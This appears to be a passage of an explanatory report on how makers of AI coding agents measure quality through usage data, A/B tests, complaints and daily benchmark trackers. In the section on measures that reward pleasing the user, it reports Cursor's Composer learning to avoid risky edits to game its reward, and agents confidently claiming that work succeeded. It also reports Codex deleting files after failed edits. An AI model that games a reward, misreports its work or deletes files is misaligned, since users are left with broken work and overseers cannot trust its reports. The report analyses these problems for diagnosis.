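In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's environment did not set up properly after a cold start, when the system has to prepare a machine from scratch. The fault was too rare to stand out in the overall figures. Replit's automated system read the affected sessions, proposed a fix, added a regression test and ran ViBench to check that ordinary sessions still worked. Engineers approved the fix and released it the same day, and users' sentiment recovered afterwards.

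Reading sessions also helps Replit interpret its averages. If runs take longer, the agent may be doing more useful work or may be stuck in a loop. If costs fall, it may have become more efficient or may have stopped doing something valuable.

Accounts of the loop differ on how much of it runs without people. In CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, Replit's chief executive calls it "autonomous". Every night, an agent analyses users' sessions and writes changes to the prompts, which then go into an A/B test. In ZenML's account, engineers review the results and decide what to release. They also choose which problems to work on and maintain the tests, which is hard to automate. If a test rewards the wrong behaviour, an automated loop will make the agent better at it.

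### When the mix of users changes

An average can rise because different people are using the agent. Suppose careful reviewers keep 70% of its code, and users who accept everything keep 95%, since they delete a little later on. With equal numbers of each, the average Keep Rate is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5%

A popular video then brings in many beginners, and the careful reviewers' share falls to 30%. The average becomes

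0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 95% = 87.5%

The agent's quality has not changed, and its Keep Rate could have risen even if the agent had become worse. If each group's Keep Rate had been 2 points lower, the new average would have been 85.5%, still 3 points above the old one.

The maker can correct for this by calculating both averages with the original 50/50 split. In the second case, that gives 80.5% instead of 82.5% and reveals the 2-point fall. The maker has to define the groups by something the agent doesn't affect, such as the age of each user's account when the period began. If it grouped users by how much code they kept, a better agent would move some of them between groups. The maker also can't adjust for differences it never recorded, which is a reason to assign users at random, as A/B tests do.

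Heavy users can also skew usage data. Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens. In this group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top 10%. Suppose the agent writes two-thirds of its code for heavy users, who keep 90% of it, while everyone else keeps 70%. The Keep Rate is then 72% averaged over users but about 83% averaged over lines of code. A change that helps people who run several agents at once but confuses everyone else could raise the per-line average and lower the per-user average.

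### Who is missing from the data

Privacy settings and contracts exclude many users from some or all of these records. The table summarises the main rules as of late 2026, based on Anthropic's data policy, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and GitHub's announcement about its coding assistant, Copilot.

| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
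|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training, and otherwise for 30 days | Anthropic normally keeps conversations for 30 days and doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in |
| Codex | OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out | OpenAI doesn't train on conversations by default |
| Cursor | Cursor may store and use code, prompts and editor actions unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |
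| GitHub Copilot | Since April 24, 2026, GitHub may train on prompts, code snippets and accepted suggestions unless the user opts out | GitHub doesn't train on data from Business and Enterprise accounts |

Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that administrators can stop team members from turning off Privacy Mode. Cursor does not say whether Keep Rate includes people who use this mode.

Some large customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the vendor will not store their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code to qualified Enterprise accounts, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. Its strongest generally available models, the Fable series, have at least 30 days of retention by default because, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use these models with zero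 retention.

Model makers often get less usage data from customers who reach a model through another company's cloud. Claude Code's telemetry is normally off by default on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Foundry. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. That has since changed, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now states that it does not support sharing content with model makers.

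Permission to train on a conversation is also different from permission to read it. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session, and may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If a user gives a bad rating and answers no, Anthropic learns that something went wrong but can't read the transcript to find out what. Users in organisations with zero data retention never see the second question.

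These gaps matter more because the missing users probably differ from the rest. Banks and hospitals have stricter rules than hobbyists and use different software. A bank's old payment system may therefore be missing from the usage data as well as from the core suite.

A maker can't learn how hidden sessions went by collecting more data from the users it can already see. Suppose it sees 60% of sessions, and 80% of those go well. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if every hidden session fails, to 88%, if every one succeeds. The true rate is probably much closer to 80%, but more visible sessions wouldn't narrow the range as long as 40% of sessions stay hidden.

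### Privacy and diagnosis

Customers have good reasons for these limits. Source code is valuable property, and a conversation may contain passwords or patients' records. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript, Anthropic removes known types of access keys but uploads the code and file contents unchanged.

Regulated companies may have to withhold session data from the agent's maker. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the concerns of more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted about data retention. Many work under rules that restrict who may see legal papers, unpublished information or drug-safety reports, so an engineer from the agent's maker couldn't just open a session to look for a bug. Without such protections, many of these companies would not use the product, and the maker would still have no data from them.

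Privacy limits mainly make faults harder to explain. An alert can show that one model's file edits are failing twice as often as usual, but without the text of the edits, an engineer can't tell whether the model is misquoting the file or a user's formatting hook has changed it. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's investigation of faults in 2025 for a similar reason. If a fault affects only the customers with the strictest privacy terms, they may also wait longest for a fix.

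Vendors have started to reduce a similar conflict in misuse detection. Anthropic's new system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated monitoring looks for signs of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. OpenAI is testing a system that sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

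Makers could use the same idea to find faults in the agent's work, though neither system does this. An agent could calculate Keep Rate on the user's computer and send back only the percentage, or send only counts of tool errors by category. These figures are enough to detect many regressions. To find the cause, engineers could ask affected users to share conversations, and a few dozen may be enough.

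A maker's terms for using shared data probably affect how many people agree to share it. Anthropic promises not to train on transcripts that users share after rating a session. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation when a user sends feedback, even if that user has opted out of training, which gives cautious users a reason not to send any. Anthropic also has a programme for companies to volunteer their Claude Code data for training, but accounts with zero retention can't join. Programmers on those accounts who find a fault can still reproduce it in a small project with no confidential code and send that.

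## A/B tests on live users

In an A/B test, the maker randomly assigns users to two versions of the agent and runs both over the same days. Both groups then have about the same mix of beginners and heavy users, and of traits the maker never recorded, so changes in who uses the agent don't distort the comparison.

### One experiment from start to finish

GitHub describes such an experiment in *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation*. The company had language models analyse whole sessions and found that Copilot CLI, the command-line version of its agent, was handing too many simple jobs to subagents. A subagent would often search the codebase for things the main agent already had in its context, while the main agent waited.

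Engineers hypothesized that more selective delegation would reduce failures and waiting. They changed the agent's guidance so that the agent does focused work itself, uses subagents for broad or parallel work, and keeps working while the subagents run. They checked the new version offline with existing benchmarks and automatically generated regression tests before A/B testing it, first on GitHub's staff and then on the public.

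Tool failures per session fell by 23%. Waiting time fell by 3% at the 75th percentile and 5% at the 95th. GitHub found no regression in its quality measures and released the new version to everyone.

It doesn't say how many users took part, or which measure it had chosen in advance as the decisive one. A full plan would settle four things before the test starts:

1. The main measure, such as the share of sessions without a failed tool call. If a maker looks at 20 independent measures with a 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.
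2. The guard measures, such as latency and cost, and how much worse each may get. The maker can still accept a loss knowingly. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a stronger reasoning model raised positive feedback on code reviews by 6% but made them take 16% longer, and the company considered this a good trade.
3. The stopping rule, for example two full weeks, so that weekdays and weekends count equally in both groups. A maker that checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Stopping early because the new version is doing harm is a different matter, and the plan should allow it.
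4. The rollout, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then half. The first step is there to catch disasters. If a bug crashes one session in 1,000, then 3,000 sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one crash.

### Why makers assign users and not requests

The software usually assigns people to groups by account number, so the same person gets the same version every day. Assigning each request separately would produce many more units to compare, but each version would then affect the other's results. The new version would often continue a conversation that the old one had started, and a user who got a bad answer from one version might check the other's work more suspiciously.

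Switching an agent between two versions at random would also distort the measured costs. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) explains that a model's vendor can reuse earlier processing only if the beginning of the prompt is exactly the same, and that reused tokens can cost a tenth as much. Versions with different system prompts can't share that processing, so the agent would look slower and more expensive than either version does alone.

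The reported result also depends on whether the maker measures it per turn or per user. In a seven-day experiment in Microsoft's editor VS Code, Copilot loaded the full descriptions of most tools only when the model needed them. Total token use fell by 11% for the median turn and by 18% for the median user. The per-user figure is closer to what a typical customer would notice on the bill.

Even users are not always independent, because two colleagues in different groups may work on the same codebase, where one version of the agent reads code that the other wrote. Assigning whole teams to the same version avoids this but leaves fewer independent units.

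### How many users an experiment needs

Suppose a maker wants to detect a rise in the share of successful sessions from 80% to 81%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. A common shortcut for the number of independent sessions per version is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the current rate and δ is the difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Here n is 16 × 0.16 / 0.0001, or 25,600. (The longer formula for separate sets of tasks gives about 24,600.)

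Sessions from the same user are not independent, however. Someone with a tidy codebase and good tests will tend to have good sessions all month. If each user contributes m sessions and ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same user, the maker has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8. The experiment then needs about 123,000 sessions per version, from about 6,100 users. A maker that treats every session as independent would have a false-alarm rate of about 37%.

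Running the experiment for longer doesn't help much. With 40 sessions per user instead of 20, the maker still needs about 5,600 users per version, and no number of sessions brings the figure below 5,120 (n × ρ). A record of how each user was doing before the test helps more. If everyone has 20 earlier sessions and their individual success rates are steady, adjusting for those rates cuts the requirement to about 1,900 users per version, though this can't be done for new customers, who have no earlier sessions.

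A large maker can easily find 6,100 users. Without that adjustment, a start-up with 3,000 customers, 1,500 on each version, could detect only differences of about 2 points or more.

### Users with unusual set-ups

If only 2% of users have a particular configuration, the maker needs about 307,000 users per version (6,144 / 0.02) to detect the same 1-point effect among them. If one user in 10,000 has it, the maker needs about 61 million. The maker can therefore learn almost nothing from A/B tests about small effects on heavily customised set-ups.

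Large faults are easier to find if the maker knows which users they affect. Suppose a new version lowers the success rate by 10 points for the 2% of users who combine a formatting hook with subagents, and has no effect on anyone else. The overall rate falls by only 0.2 points, and detecting that takes about 154,000 users per version. If the maker compares only the affected users, it needs about 70 per version, and a sample of about 3,500 users per version would include that many.

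Testing each of the 12,288 configurations in the earlier example separately at a 5% threshold would produce about 600 false alarms even if the new version were identical to the old one. It makes more sense to choose a few groups in advance, such as users with hooks or very large codebases, and to repeat the test if one of them shows a surprising result.

Cursor reported differences of this kind in November 2025 for semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of by exact words. ZenML (2025) reports that code retention rose by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in large codebases, which AI Engineer (2026) defines as those with at least 1,000 files. The overall figure is low partly because many requests gain little from semantic search.

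Katz gives a second example in *Dynamic context discovery*. Cursor moved the descriptions of external tools into files that the agent opens when needed. In runs that called a tool through MCP, total token use fell by 46.9%. The saving varied greatly with the number of MCP connections a user had installed, and a user with none would gain nothing.

### Cursor's test of a costlier summarising model

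Heule and Katz report an A/B test in which a more expensive model summarised conversations that had reached the input limit. Summaries can lose early instructions, so the change could plausibly have helped, but it made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, and Cursor decided it was not worth the cost.

*Evaluation-First*, a commentary on Cursor's article, points out that the company doesn't disclose the sample sizes of its experiments. Without them, readers can't tell whether the true effect is close to zero or the test was too small to detect a modest one.

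Which sessions Cursor counted also matters, because short ones never need a summary. Suppose one session in ten needs one, and the better model raises the success rate of those sessions by 2 points. The success rate over all sessions then rises by 0.2 points, and detecting that again takes about 154,000 users per version. Counting only the sessions that reached the limit reduces this to about 3,800 users. That comparison is fair because the two versions behave identically until the first summary.

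Either way, Cursor's decision was reasonable, because a company doesn't have to prove that a more expensive component is useless before rejecting it. But the result doesn't rule out a benefit for people who work in one conversation all day.

### Copilot's offline and live tests

GitHub says it runs more than 4,000 offline tests and switches some of its staff to a new model before a wider release. The offline tests can stop a bad version before it reaches users. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes giving the code review agent the search tools from Copilot CLI. In offline benchmarks, its reviews then cost more and found fewer problems.

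Transcripts showed the review agent browsing the whole codebase because its tools' instructions suited a general assistant. Engineers rewrote the instructions to make the agent start from the changed lines and look for specific evidence. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in the control group, with no sign of lower quality. Similar instructions didn't bring the same benefit in Copilot CLI, where users often want the agent to explore.

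Offline and live tests often measure different things. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, GitHub reports that it cut the default set of tools from about 40 to 13. Success rates on offline benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, while the live result it reports is a 400-millisecond drop in average response time. GitHub also reports that the right tool was already loaded for 72% of tool calls in a pre-release version, compared with 19% in the stable version. That comparison isn't an A/B test, because people choose to install the pre-release version.

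Caldwell and U give the most detailed figures for live tests:

| Change | Length | Models | Median tokens per user | Median time to complete a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions on demand | four days | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 9% and 11% lower | 5% shorter |
| Tool descriptions on demand | seven days | Anthropic models | 18% lower | not given |
| Tool search on the user's computer | two weeks | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | not given | 2% and 1% shorter |
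| Permanent connection to the model | not given | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | not given | 14% and 12% shorter |

A few days are enough for these measures because every request supplies data and some of the effects are large. The permanent connection also raised the number of active users by 1.3% with one model and 2.2% with the other, so people seem to use a faster agent more.

Few of GitHub's accounts quantify how much the agent's work improved for live users. "No regression" is hard to interpret without a margin of error, since a small test would probably miss a 1-point loss. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test of Cursor's model Composer 1.5 in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. It doesn't give margins of error either.

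Some effects are so large that random assignment is unnecessary. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes a fault in Amazon's coding agent that made over a quarter of its text searches fail silently. After engineers added one line to the search tool's description, the share of incorrect search patterns fell from 26.1% to 0.3%, a drop too large for any plausible change in the mix of users to explain.

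### Slow effects and overlapping experiments

A two-week test is too short to detect some of the most important effects. A version that writes slightly more tangled code may look fine until somebody has to modify it three months later. The maker can keep a few percent of users on the old version for months and compare them with the rest, but it then has to maintain both versions. The maker may also have replaced the model before the comparison is finished.

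Even the quick measures take longer when tasks are longer. Jackson and colleagues say that users now usually respond within an hour of Cursor's model suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work for several hours between messages, so users will respond less often, though each response will be about a finished piece of work.

Users also change their habits. Someone used to long plans may reject the first few short ones but later prefer them, or may try a new feature for a week and then forget it. Comparing the effect on the same users in the first and third weeks can reveal this. New customers are useful here because they have no old habits to unlearn.

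Makers usually run many experiments at once, and ten experiments with two versions each create 1,024 configurations. Assigning users to each experiment independently and at random keeps its average result fair, since both of its groups contain the same mixture of the other nine experiments. But if one experiment adds a rule to always run the tests and another adds a rule to finish quickly, users who get both may have a worse agent than either average suggests. Detecting a 1-point interaction between two changes takes about four times as many users as detecting a 1-point effect of one change.

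Overlapping experiments can also make a bug harder to reproduce, as two did at Anthropic in 2026. Groups can affect each other through shared machines. If the new version sends so many more requests that it slows the servers, the control group becomes slower too, and the comparison understates the harm.

### Measures that reward pleasing the user

An A/B test can pick the wrong version if its main measure can improve without the agent doing better work. GitHub Copilot's code completion suggests the next few lines as the user types, and GitHub originally optimised it for the share of suggestions that users accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. During training, an early version of the new model then instead wrote completions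 that were too long and had too many comments.

Cursor had a similar problem with Composer, which it trains on users' reactions. The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The same flaw could distort an A/B test, because a version that edits only when success is almost certain will have a higher Keep Rate but leave users more of the difficult work. Measuring completed tasks per user as well helps guard against this.

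Ratings and follow-up messages can also be misleading. If an agent confidently reports that everything works, the user may send a friendly reply and may not discover the bug until the next week. For its code reviewer, GitHub therefore tracks whether developers fix the reported problems before merging, as well as counting thumbs up and thumbs down.

### Testing on paying developers without notice

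In *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (2026), the developer ramoz, who paid $200 a month for Claude Code, complained about an experiment on its plan mode. In this mode, the agent describes its intended changes before editing any code. The plans had become terse, and when ramoz asked why, Claude cited instructions to keep them to 40 lines and leave out context sections. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* lists four variants of the test, named null, trim, cut and cap.

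Chris Lloyd, who ran the test at Anthropic, replied the same day in the Hacker News discussion of ramoz's post. Lloyd hypothesized that with shorter plans, users would hit their rate limits less often and still get similar results. A few thousand people, including ramoz, had received the strictest variant. Early results showed little effect on rate limits, so Lloyd ended the experiment. A modest effect would have been hard to detect with groups of that size. If 10% of users hit a limit in a given week, 3,000 users per version are enough to detect a fall of about 2 percentage points, but not 1.

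ramoz thanked Lloyd and apologised for the noise, but other people in the discussion kept arguing. Defenders of the test said that the alternative is to change the product for everyone at once, without knowing whether the change helps. Critics replied that testing the position of a button is different from testing the work a professional relies on. One user had spent an estimated 400 hours on instructions and other safeguards against psychological and financial harm, and wrote that a single unexpected behaviour could be debilitating for days or weeks. An average over a few thousand people would not reveal harm of that kind.

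Another objection was that hidden tests spoil customers' own research. If a team compares Claude Code with and without an instruction file, and Anthropic changes the planning prompt halfway through, the team may attribute the difference to the file. A defender answered that the agent's results vary anyway, but repeated trials average out random variation, not a change that affects only the second half of them.

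A second dispute in 2026 began when Anthropic tested offering Claude Code only on its Max plans, which start at $100 a month, and not on the cheaper Pro plan. Willison, who teaches people to use coding agents, objected that students would need a tool they could afford, and blamed a "testing" culture in which even bad ideas are considered worth trying. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said that existing subscribers were not affected. According to Noqta (2026), Avasare later said it was a mistake to change the public pricing page and documentation for the test, and Anthropic restored both. The public changes had alarmed many people who were not in the test.

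Such episodes are especially damaging to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the company has tried to build a reputation for being more transparent than its competitors, in an article about accusations that it had changed Claude without being candid.

One commenter suggested asking for volunteers and paying them in credits or higher limits. Random assignment among volunteers still gives a fair comparison, but only for people who volunteer, and the sample shrinks. If one user in ten agreed, the experiment on a configuration that 2% of users have would need a pool of about 3 million users per version instead of 307,000. Telling users about the test and letting them opt out would probably keep more of them in it than asking for volunteers. The notice might influence their ratings, but it would have less effect on measures such as tool errors.

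Claude Code users could already opt out of some experiments by turning off telemetry. In April 2026, users noticed that doing so also cut the time Anthropic stored their processed prompts from an hour to five minutes. Gamma Interface (2026) recounts Cherny's explanation that Claude Code fetches experimental settings from Anthropic's servers only when telemetry is on. With telemetry off, it uses the built-in default, which was still five minutes. Anthropic changed the default for the sessions that benefit from an hour and promised settings that let users choose for themselves.

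The episode also shows that people with telemetry off never enter these experiments. The same setting turns off satisfaction surveys, according to Anthropic's documentation. Turning telemetry off can help a team that wants to test its own set-up. If it is off in both conditions, Claude Code uses its built-in defaults throughout, according to dsebastien's notes on the software. Turning off automatic updates and fixing the model version would also help, although Anthropic could still change something on its servers.

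## Complaints, feedback reports and social media

People who turn telemetry off can still complain, as can customers whose contracts prevent the maker from seeing their sessions. Complaints also describe problems that nobody thought to measure. A complaint's usefulness to engineers depends mainly on the evidence that comes with it.

### What each channel carries

A feedback command inside the product can supply the most evidence. In Codex, a user types /feedback, picks a label (bug, good result, bad result or other) and adds a comment. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who heads Codex, explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that OpenAI can trace such a report to the exact hardware that ran the model.

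Issue trackers, such as the public list of Codex bugs on GitHub, are the usual place for a reproducible example, meaning a few commands that anyone can run to see the fault.

Posts on forums and social media usually contain less detail. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone at a pharmaceutical company described a demonstration for management, the day after an update, in which each step took 20 minutes instead of 2. OpenAI could compare those times with its own records, but without a transcript an engineer can't tell whether the servers were slow or the agent kept retrying something. Another user wrote only that OpenAI had ruined Codex in the last two or three days, which gives an engineer nothing to look up.

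A post can be strong evidence if the user has investigated first. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), which included a log line showing that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had been redirecting accounts that its automatic checks flagged for possible cybersecurity misuse, and a bug had wrongly flagged some users. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company planned to tell users when it redirected them.

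Makers also hear from some customers directly. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team shows new products to a few early customers and welcomes harsh feedback, "the more brutal the better". The team can ask these customers follow-up questions, which is harder with an anonymous post. Wu also said that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack, can watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each, and notify the engineer who last changed the affected code.

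### How the Codex team reads Reddit and X

Embiricos, the Codex product lead, says in a podcast excerpt on the page *Alexander Embiricos* that "a few of us are constantly on Reddit". Embiricos has been paying more attention to Reddit and finds it "a little more negative but real actually". According to Video Highlight's summary of the interview, conversations on X are more personal, while Reddit's votes show more clearly what matters to the community. Podcasts Distilled associates X with hype.

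A vote for a complaint is weaker evidence than a report, because the voter may not have had the same problem. They may have found the complaint funny or already been annoyed about prices.

In Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, a podcast transcript from February 2026, Sottiaux describes using Codex to summarise the main themes in replies on X and to file bugs in the team's tracker. A separate daily job searches the web for new comments about Codex and sends Sottiaux a short report.

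### From "Codex feels slow" to a fix

One fault in Codex took 100 days from release to repair. The user who traced it, johnzfitch, gives its history in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*.

When Codex runs a program such as Python, it normally passes on the user's environment variables, which are settings that tell programs where to find shared libraries, among other things. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI merged a security change that deleted some of these variables as Codex started up, and released it the next day. Most users noticed nothing, but some people who did heavy numerical work had libraries in unusual places, and their programs could no longer find them. Often the programs showed no error message and switched to slower libraries, or used the main processor for work that should have run on a graphics processor. These users saw timeouts and reported that Codex felt slow.

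johnzfitch noticed a group of reports about missing environment variables and connected them with the security change. The test was simple: print the variable in an ordinary terminal, then have Codex print it. The first showed the right value and the second showed nothing. A benchmark that multiplies matrices took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it.

On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch posted the cause, the test and the timings on GitHub. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked johnzfitch in the release notes. The fix removed the security measure from the command-line agent but kept it in a separate component that relays requests to the model.

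The repair took a day once somebody had found the cause. Identifying the cause must have raised the report's priority, since engineers could check it in minutes and knew which change to undo. A vague complaint about speed, perhaps from a user with the same fault, would have taken days to investigate, with no guarantee of finding anything.

### Why counting complaints fails

Suppose a maker receives an average of 100 complaints a day. If people complain independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so anything from 90 to 110 is ordinary.

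Now a new release introduces a fault that affects 2% of sessions and makes the people in them five times as likely to complain. The expected number becomes

100 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 5) = 108.

Even without the fault, more than a fifth of days would bring 108 complaints or more. Nobody watching the total would notice.

Sorting the complaints by theme makes the same fault obvious. Suppose the eight extra complaints are all about failed file edits, which normally draw two complaints a day and now draw ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 21,000 days. A maker that tracks 50 such themes would still get a false alarm like this less than once a year.

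Another weakness of the total is that it grows with the number of users. Codex use had grown twentyfold between August and mid-December 2025, when the Embiricos interview came out. If growth was steady, that is about 18% a week, so 100 complaints a day would become 118 a day after one week with no change in quality. Dividing the total by the number of sessions corrects for this.

Grouping complaints by theme helps less when one fault has several symptoms. The missing environment variables could lead to complaints about slowness, timeouts, idle graphics processors and libraries that wouldn't load. If eight extra complaints in a day were spread evenly over these four themes, each would rise from its usual two to four, but a theme that averages two a day gets at least four by chance on about one day in seven. Grouping these complaints by the user's set-up would work better, but it requires a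 channel that records the set-up.

OpenAI's reason for linking feedback to hardware was similar. If ten groups of servers each get ten complaints a day and a fault doubles the complaints from one group, the total rises from 100 to 110, which is unremarkable. The affected group's count rises from 10 to 20, which would happen by chance about once in 290 days. Tibo wanted users to send more feedback for this purpose, because a doubling would be invisible if each group got only one complaint a day.

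### Who complains, and when

These calculations assume that people complain independently, but in public they don't. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user says Codex keeps hanging and suspects an outage, another says it gets stuck on simple tasks, and a third thinks it was better in preview. Another writes "Me too" without making clear which complaint they share. One is glad not to be alone and says that Cursor has been improving while Codex gets worse. A count of the replies would show many reports of one decline, but the users could be describing several unrelated faults, or one outage and some disappointment. The maker also can't tell from a post whether someone who praises a rival has switched to it or always preferred it. Feedback attached to a real session at least comes from someone who was using the product.

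Many people with a real problem never report it. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code CLI was broken*, a user listed several faults in Claude Code, then said they had reported none of them and didn't intend to. The user thought that people who build software by prompting alone mostly don't care about such details, and that people who do care rarely like AI tools enough to spend their own time on bug reports. If this one person's theory is even partly right, the faults that careful programmers mind most are among the least reported.

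Luck produces sincere complaints too. If 100,000 users each give an agent 20 jobs a week, and each job has a 70% chance of success, about 500 users will see 12 or more failures in any one week. Those who had a good week before will have good reason to think the agent got worse, even though it hasn't changed.

Expectations and tasks also change over time. In a discussion started by turnsout, the commenter BoorishBears, who runs a consumer product built on a language model, wrote that power users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic says otherwise. BoorishBears suggested several reasons:

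- Users start with short conversations and later have longer ones, in which models do worse.
- The "same task" now involves a codebase with another month of development in it.
- New users explain things carefully, then leave out details as they grow confident.
- A job that seems similar to a person, such as the same feature in another programming language, can be quite different for the model.

BoorishBears had also several times announced an improvement that, by mistake, never reached users. Users promptly wrote in anyway to say that the lost performance was back.

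Sometimes the user's own configuration has changed. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a user complained that the newer models took instructions less seriously than the two older ones OpenAI had retired from Codex. The user then found that the personality setting had somehow changed from Pragmatic to Friendly. Changing it back seemed to help, though other differences remained.

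Complaints are still worth investigating. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the many complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were "grounded in real problems". BoorishBears adds that a tool's makers take longer to find a real fault because users would be complaining anyway. Reports of new kinds of failure are more informative than reports of a general decline. When someone on Hacker News suggested that users' expectations had simply risen, another user replied that Claude had begun to get caught in loops and to fail ten times in a row to run a script it had written. Engineers can search transcripts for both kinds of failure.

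### OpenAI's investigation of Codex in autumn 2025

OpenAI released the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, and complaints about Codex grew over the following weeks. The company's main product measures showed no decline, and its staff had not noticed one. But some staff had been using a different set-up from customers, so their experience was weak evidence. OpenAI moved all staff to the customers' set-up until its investigation was over.

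It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, and started removing 80 more. Each flag was another possible cause to rule out. The new /feedback command came out the day after OpenAI announced the investigation, and engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A small team spent a week solely on proposing and testing explanations.

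Tibo reports these findings:

- **Older hardware.** OpenAI trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention from details such as the model, the Codex version, the time of day and the hardware. It also ran its tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse in the tests, and the retention data gave this some support, so OpenAI stopped using them.
- **Repeated summaries.** More sessions were reaching the point where Codex summarises the conversation and starts afresh, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary. Codex had sometimes been summarising its own summaries. OpenAI reduced this and added a warning about long conversations.
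- **Deleted files.** When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again. If the user interrupted at the wrong moment, the file was gone. This was rare, but OpenAI planned immediate measures against it because the damage could be serious.
- **Long waits.** Users said that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. In some of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands and allowing more time at each attempt.
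- **Mixed languages.** Some answers switched language in the middle, in one case from English to Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained sampling, a method that restricts which tokens the model may produce next.

The last fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, a core suite of 500 trials would contain about one such answer, and a grader that looked only at the code would pass it. But users would easily notice a paragraph of Korean. The engineers found the bug first, then matched it to the complaints and learned from them what harm it had been doing.

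Engineers ruled out other suspected causes. They reviewed over 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model, and compared the exact tokens it had sent over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which had no effect on performance. Tests also showed that web search and two months of prompt changes were not the cause.

Tibo concludes that the complaints came from a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex, rather than from one large fault. For example, users had been adding more MCP tools. Tibo recommends simple set-ups and short conversations. The conclusion is plausible, but Tibo gives the share of sessions affected only for the language bug, so readers can't work out how much of the discontent these findings explain.

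The investigation also missed the deleted environment variables, which had been causing trouble for a month when Tibo's report came out. OpenAI had tested every version of Codex since 0.40, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. Presumably the test machines kept their libraries in the usual places, so every version did equally well on them. The fault was severe but affected only a few users with a particular configuration, so a search for a general decline was unlikely to find it.

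### Independent daily trackers

Some outsiders try to settle arguments about whether coding agents have got worse by running the same test every day, so that harder tasks and rising expectations don't affect the results. The best-known tracker comes from MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the companies that make the models. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says Anthropic's account of faults in 2025 prompted the tracker. MarginLab runs the newest release of Claude Code without adding its own harness, so it can detect faults in Anthropic's harness as well as in the model.

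Marginlab's Claude Code tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that, by the tracker's own thresholds, a one-day score has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 trials) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 trials). A fall from 60% to 50% could therefore go unnoticed on the day it happened. With a 5% significance threshold, daily testing would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, half of them for apparent improvements.

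These thresholds may be too strict if the 50 tasks stay the same, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out from day to day. If two runs disagree on about 22% of tasks, as data from Bjarnason and colleagues imply for another benchmark, the threshold would be a change of about 9 points from the long-run average. The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also matter little here, because an impossible task fails every day.

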